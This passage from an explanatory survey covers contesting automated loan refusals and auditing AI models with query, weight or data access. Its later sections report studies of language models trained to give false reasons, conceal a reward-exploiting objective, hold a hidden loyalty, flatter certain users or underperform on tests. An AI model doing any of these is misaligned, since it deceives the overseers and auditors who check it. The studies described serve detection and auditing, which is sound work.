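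In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Failing to reach the qualifying score is not a specific enough reason. Attribution suits this duty well, because the largest negative contributions are natural candidates for the principal reasons. For scoring systems, the official commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who barely passed. In the earlier loan example, changing the comparison changed the applicant's main problem from debt to income. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give her different reasons and both comply with the rule.

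### Why an error nearby may not overturn a refusal

An explanation can meet a duty to inform without helping a rejected applicant win her case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. Recourse means showing the applicant what to change before she reapplies, with the refusal left in place, while contestability means giving her evidence that the refusal was wrong.

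They define "wrong" by the lender's own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with file x repays, and p̂(x) the model's estimate. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above a threshold τ:

correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x̃ is the lender's file on the applicant, including any mistakes. If the two decisions differ, the applicant has what Freiesleben and colleagues call epistemic grounds to contest. She has stronger, normative grounds if she would have repaid, but usually nobody can know that in advance.

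People often judge an explanation by comparing it with what they would expect of a sensible lender. The table shows what follows if the explanation conflicts with that expectation and the expectation is correct.

| Explanation | Expectation | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere near her file |
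| Anchor | A certain fact is enough for approval | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere near her file |
| LIME | Asking for a larger loan should not improve her chances | The model's estimate is wrong somewhere near her file |

Suppose the model refuses the applicant with a debt of $20,000 but would approve her at $19,900. If both files deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. The mistake could be the approval at $19,900, in which case her refusal stands. Similar files can also deserve different decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

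Whether an anchor reveals wrong refusals depends on how many files meet both the anchor's condition and the lender's condition for approval. Suppose an anchor says that low income leads to refusal with a precision of 95 percent, while the lender's own rules say that a guarantor is enough for approval. If 8 percent of nearby files have both a low income and a guarantor, the model can approve at most 5 percent of the nearby low-income files, so it must wrongly refuse at least 3 percent of all nearby files. The applicant may not be among those wrongly refused. If she has a guarantor, her refusal is wrong, but the lender's rule proves this without the anchor.

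LIME provides the weakest evidence. Even if its line fits well enough to prove that an estimate is wrong, the error may not affect any decision. The model might estimate a 32 percent chance of repayment for a large loan and 30 percent for a smaller one. It may have ranked the two loans in the wrong order, but a lender that requires at least 50 percent would refuse both.

### Evidence that could overturn it

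Freiesleben and colleagues propose better evidence, starting with disagreement between equally good models. A vendor could train 100 models with the same method and data, changing only choices such as the random starting values. Suppose 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If approval is correct, 70 percent of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 percent are. Either way:

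chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 30%

This assumes that her file is accurate and that the vendor has no reason to prefer the model it chose. Even then, disagreement among the models doesn't show that the lender was wrong to refuse her, since most of the models also reject her. It seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically. If every model rejected her, that wouldn't prove the refusal right either, because they could all share the same error. The lender can't run this test with query access, because only the vendor can retrain its model.

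A mistake in the file is more decisive. Suppose the record shows five recent loan applications because the bureau counted two of them twice. The counterfactual "With two fewer loan applications, you would have scored 604" is then evidence that she should have passed, rather than advice for next year. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to find such mistakes by seeing the data about them and testing a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

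The applicant could also present facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence doesn't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the models make the best possible use of it. The proof applies to a decision threshold of 50 percent. With other thresholds, extra evidence can lead to more mistakes but a smaller total loss. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new contract, so the applicant would have to persuade a person that it matters.

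Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. The case is strong for mistakes in the file, because Article 15 lets people check their data, and for new facts, because people can express their point of view on an automated decision. It is weaker for disagreement between models, because the CJEU's judgment concerns the procedure "actually applied", and the vendor never applied the other 99 models to a real decision. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models, answering queries and reviewing new evidence would be expensive and could expose company secrets. But they argue that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

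### What counterfactuals can still do

Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations as an answer to the GDPR, expected them to help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote (2026) defend a limited version of that claim in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They argue that contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it.

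Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has a reason to demand a review, whether or not this is the smallest change that would have helped him. This doesn't contradict the argument about nearby errors, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical grounds aside. A model can predict repayment accurately and still use a characteristic that the law forbids it to use.

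The right counterfactual can be hard to find, however. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject someone if only their race or only their sex were different, but would accept them if both were. So an investigator has to test combinations of changes. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in seven combinations, and ten in 1,023. A model can also discriminate through a substitute such as a postcode, so changing the race field, if there is one, might reveal nothing.

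Counterfactuals can also show a person which facts to present. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron. He can therefore argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him, though he needs considerable medical knowledge to do so.

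Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in a person's file. A woman whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio would discover the error only if her counterfactual happened to mention the ratio. Huang and Grote say the bank should simply ask her to check her record.

Lenders can choose counterfactuals that suit them, so Huang and Grote would let the affected person choose a limited number of queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The refused applicant might use one query to test the effect of correcting her loan applications and another to test a different postcode. The limit is necessary because many queries could reveal the model or other people's data, but she could miss the query that would have helped her. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money and that counterfactuals alone are unlikely to be enough.

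### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks lenders should give people a justification instead of a technical explanation. He compares a model's calculation to what goes on in a judge's mind. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the judge's mood or the firing of neurons. A lender shouldn't simply write that the score was too low, just as a judge who consults an expert can't write only that the expert decided the case.

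Part of his evidence is that technical explanations confuse the people who receive them. In studies he co-wrote, lawyers were unsure what to make of text in which tools such as LIME and SHAP had marked the most influential passages. He prefers the approach in guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, a company should state what categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile from them and how it uses the profile in the decision.

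To justify its decision to the refused applicant, the lender might say that it requires a score of 600, that five recent loan applications lowered hers, and that it considers frequent applications a sign of financial difficulty. It would also cite the rule that allows it to use this information and explain how to object. She could then dispute the facts, the rule or the reasoning, which is hard to do when she is given only "−48".

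A lender can write a persuasive justification for a decision that the model made on other grounds. A judge's written reasons carry weight partly because an appeal court can examine whether they support the result. Similarly, if the lender's stated reasons would also have led it to refuse many applicants it approved, they don't justify this refusal. The GDPR also requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied. A justification therefore still needs attributions or direct queries to show that the loan applications affected the score.

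Górski suggests that a language model guided by logical rules could write the justification from the facts of the case and the output of explanation tools, though he warns that such models can invent facts. The lender would have to check each stated reason against the file, its own policy and the vendor's model before sending the letter.

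## What does access beyond queries add?

A regulator who doubts the lender's letters may be able to demand more than query access, such as permission to inspect the model's weights or copies of the vendor's training data and internal test reports. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because they can prove that a fault exists but can't prove that there are none. Even a million invented loan files cover only a tiny share of the possible ones, so the auditor has to guess where the faults might be. A developer that knows which files the auditor will send can also correct the outputs for those files without fixing the underlying fault.

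### What weights add and what documents add

An auditor with the weights can calculate the gradient exactly, instead of estimating it from many queries, and use it to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also alter the model's internal state, which can reveal faults that ordinary inputs rarely trigger. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can show whether the model still has an ability that the developer tried to remove.

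Access to a model's weights might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only check whether it does so in the cases tested. If a classifier that reads the model's internal state can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat them differently. If the classifier can distinguish them, that is weaker evidence that the model does treat them differently, because a model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

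Documents and data show how the developer built the model. If a developer trained a model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group, the developer's notes on its methods could alert an auditor to a likely bias. Internal test reports show what the developer has already checked, so the auditor can test something else. Researchers examining widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues add that developers may take fewer risks if they know someone will read their records.

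### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because queries test the model that makes the decisions. Documents can't replace such tests. When X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of a user's feed comes from accounts the user follows. But they couldn't tell exactly how the system would behave, because systems with the same structure can behave very differently.

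The weights belong to the deployed model, but queries reveal less of the vendor's technology, and an auditor can run the same test after the vendor changes the model's design. All this assumes that the vendor gives auditors the same model it gives customers, which Cen and Alur list as a problem for future work.

Queries aren't always enough, and one proposal is to treat an audit as a statistical test to decide what else the auditor needs. Suppose a rule allows a lender's approval rates for men and women to differ by at most five percentage points. In the records of 100 men and 100 women, the lender approved 50 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women. The gap is eight points, but the margin of error is about 14 points, so the records prove neither that the lender broke the rule nor that it complied. If the law presumes compliance, the lender passes, so it has a reason to release as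 few records as possible. If the law presumes a breach, the lender fails unless it provides better evidence.

An auditor with query access could settle the matter by submitting 10,000 representative files for each sex, which would reduce the margin of error to about 1.4 points. A gap of eight points would then prove a breach, and access to the weights would add nothing. The weights could help more with finding rare cases, such as an unusual combination of entries that causes the model to refuse a good applicant.

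### Pando: the same hidden rule with different kinds of evidence

To find out how much access to a model's weights helps, researchers have to compare auditors who look for the same thing with and without that access. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each copy is given ten fields per decision but follows a randomly chosen decision tree that uses only one to four of them.

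The researchers trained a third of the models to give a short, correct reason after each decision, and another third to give a confident but false reason that named only fields outside the real rule. For example, a model that decides based on whether logging is on might say it decided because the user had access to tools. The remaining models were not trained to give reasons.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions and proposed a rule to explain them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also received the reasons the model gave when researchers started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". In others, it received the output of a tool that reads the model's internals.

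*Pando* includes a limit on how much such a tool can help. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then:

0 ≤ best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the amount of information that W gives about the decision beyond what D, V and X already give. The limit holds because knowing W can't raise the accuracy of the best guess by more than it shifts the probability of a "yes" on average, and a small amount of information can only cause a small average shift. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the tool can add at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points, to accuracy. If the model has already stated its full rule correctly, I is zero and the weights can't improve the prediction.

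The table shows the average share of correct predictions. The 90 percent margins of error are about two points either way.

| What the predictor had besides the ten decisions | No training in reasons | Correct reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
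| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models gave correct reasons, reading those reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the reasons were false or missing, gradients and relevance patching, a related method that scores how much each field contributed, added roughly three to five points. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit: the logit lens, which translates the internal state at a middle layer into words; sparse autoencoders, which split the state into features that people can label; and circuit tracing, which maps how such features affect one another.

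The last row of the table weakens the case for access to weights the most. It shows the results of a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and combined their votes. Without looking inside the model, the program came within about three points of relevance patching in two conditions and almost equalled it in the third. It did rely on knowledge about the model's form, which the vendor's documentation might supply in a real audit.

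Gradients were better at showing which fields mattered than at predicting decisions. For models without training in reasons, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. With four fields in the rule, every method predicted only 57 to 61 percent of decisions correctly, because ten decisions reveal little about where the cut-offs lie. Even so, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 34.0 to 56.7 percent. A lender could use this information to list the data behind a refusal, even if it couldn't state the whole rule.

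Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed. For the logit lens, 47 percent of the variation in scores came from which field it was scoring, and 2 percent from whether that field was part of the rule. For relevance patching, 3 percent came from the field and 56 percent from whether it was part of the rule. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the word "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision. Attention has a similar weakness, since it is a poor guide to which answer a sentence supports.

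The value of internal tools also depends on how many queries the auditor can make. When the auditor saw three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points if reasons were false or missing, and its lead shrank with more examples. The examples were also random, whereas a real auditor can choose each query based on the last answer. Changing one field at a time would show which fields affect a particular decision, much as a gradient does. Zhong and colleagues suggest this kind of querying as a next step. They also note that their models are small and their rules artificial, so success on *Pando* wouldn't guarantee success on a commercial model.

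### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *Pando*, the auditor knows that a rule exists and which fields it might use. An auditing game is more open-ended. One group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other people try to discover it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

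*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game with chat, data analysis and tools for reading the model's internals. It succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The agent had all these tools at once, so these success rates don't show which kind of access helped.

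*AuditBench* compares the tools by testing each one separately. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or inventing citations. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations, others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

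| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated auditor, Petri | Queries | 30.9% |
| Answers that the investigator begins for the model | Queries with control of the format | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the model | Queries with control of the format | 53.2% |
| Plain text that the model continues | Queries with control of the format | 58.0% |
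| A change to the internal state meant to make the model honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without the weights, but they need an API that lets the caller begin the model's answer or remove the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. They also used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

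Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models that learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Trying to make the models honest hurt results the most, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

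Some models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version, the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation. The number rose to 14 with another internal tool, which describes the model's state in words, and to 15 when the investigator used a second model to help write the start of the model's answers. The investigator could therefore have found the behaviour without access to the weights.

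None of the internal tools helped the investigator with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Querying the model for user messages did help. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations contained such people. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version.

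Results from other experiments are also mixed. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models that had learned to keep a secret. In most settings, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped an auditor discover the secret more than reading inputs and outputs alone did. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better, because a model can refuse such a question without using the secret internally. Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, and found that agents with tools that read activations predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript.

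These results mostly concern tools for interpreting a model, so they don't refute Casper and colleagues. The argument for access to weights also rests on fine-tuning and on finding inputs that make a model fail, and these comparisons tested neither. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

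### When the training data helps more

An auditor may find a planted behaviour more easily in the training data than in the model's answers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a hidden loyalty into models. Query-based audits mostly missed it, but a language model that read samples of the training data flagged some of the planted examples. They didn't test any methods that use the weights, so their result doesn't show that the data is more useful to an auditor than the weights.

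Training data could also help explain a single output. If the vendor's model refuses self-employed applicants, an auditor might want to know which past loans in the training data led it to do so. Tracing an output to training examples is called training data attribution, and most methods need the model's weights. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a substitute in which the auditor trains a new model, called a proxy, on the vendor's data, then measures how much each training example affects the proxy's output.

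The method worked reasonably well when the proxy belonged to the same broad family as the vendor's model, such as transformers, even if it was larger or smaller. It failed when the researchers chose a different family at random, even if they also trained the proxy to imitate the vendor's answers. An auditor who has the training data may therefore learn more from one line of documentation naming the model's family than from thousands of queries. Most customers of closed models cannot use the method, because it requires the complete training data.

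### Access without publishing the model

Vendors object that opening a model to auditors could leak trade secrets or let others misuse it. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the vendor's computers.

One way to give an auditor more access is a richer API, which might return log-probabilities or let the auditor fine-tune the model or run other calculations on it without copying the weights. *Pando* suggests that gradients for the input fields would be among the more useful additions. The vendor would have to choose carefully what to return, because the gradients of a linear scorecard are its secret weights. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that an auditor could reconstruct weights from the products of weights and activations. They suggest letting the vendor object to a particular request and having someone else decide the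 dispute.

A vendor could also give the auditor a mock model and mock data to experiment with freely while writing tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and return the results. This protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the vendor ran the tests on the right model. Zero-knowledge proofs can address that problem for small models.

Auditors can be given unrestricted access at the vendor's premises, on the vendor's computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts can forbid auditors to disclose what they see, and the law can bar auditors with a conflict of interest, as it does in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

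*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

The highest level might suit a model that is far more capable than earlier ones, or one whose release depends on the evaluation's results. According to the paper, outside evaluations are already part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A commitment to outside evaluation can still leave the evaluator with only API access.

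According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outsiders get to the most advanced models, and access to internals, training data and internal test results is "highly limited". Evaluators also have trouble verifying when a developer has changed the model, and often have too little time for a thorough assessment. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, frequently mention third-party assessments without naming the assessors, which makes it hard for others to judge how independent the assessors were or what access they had.
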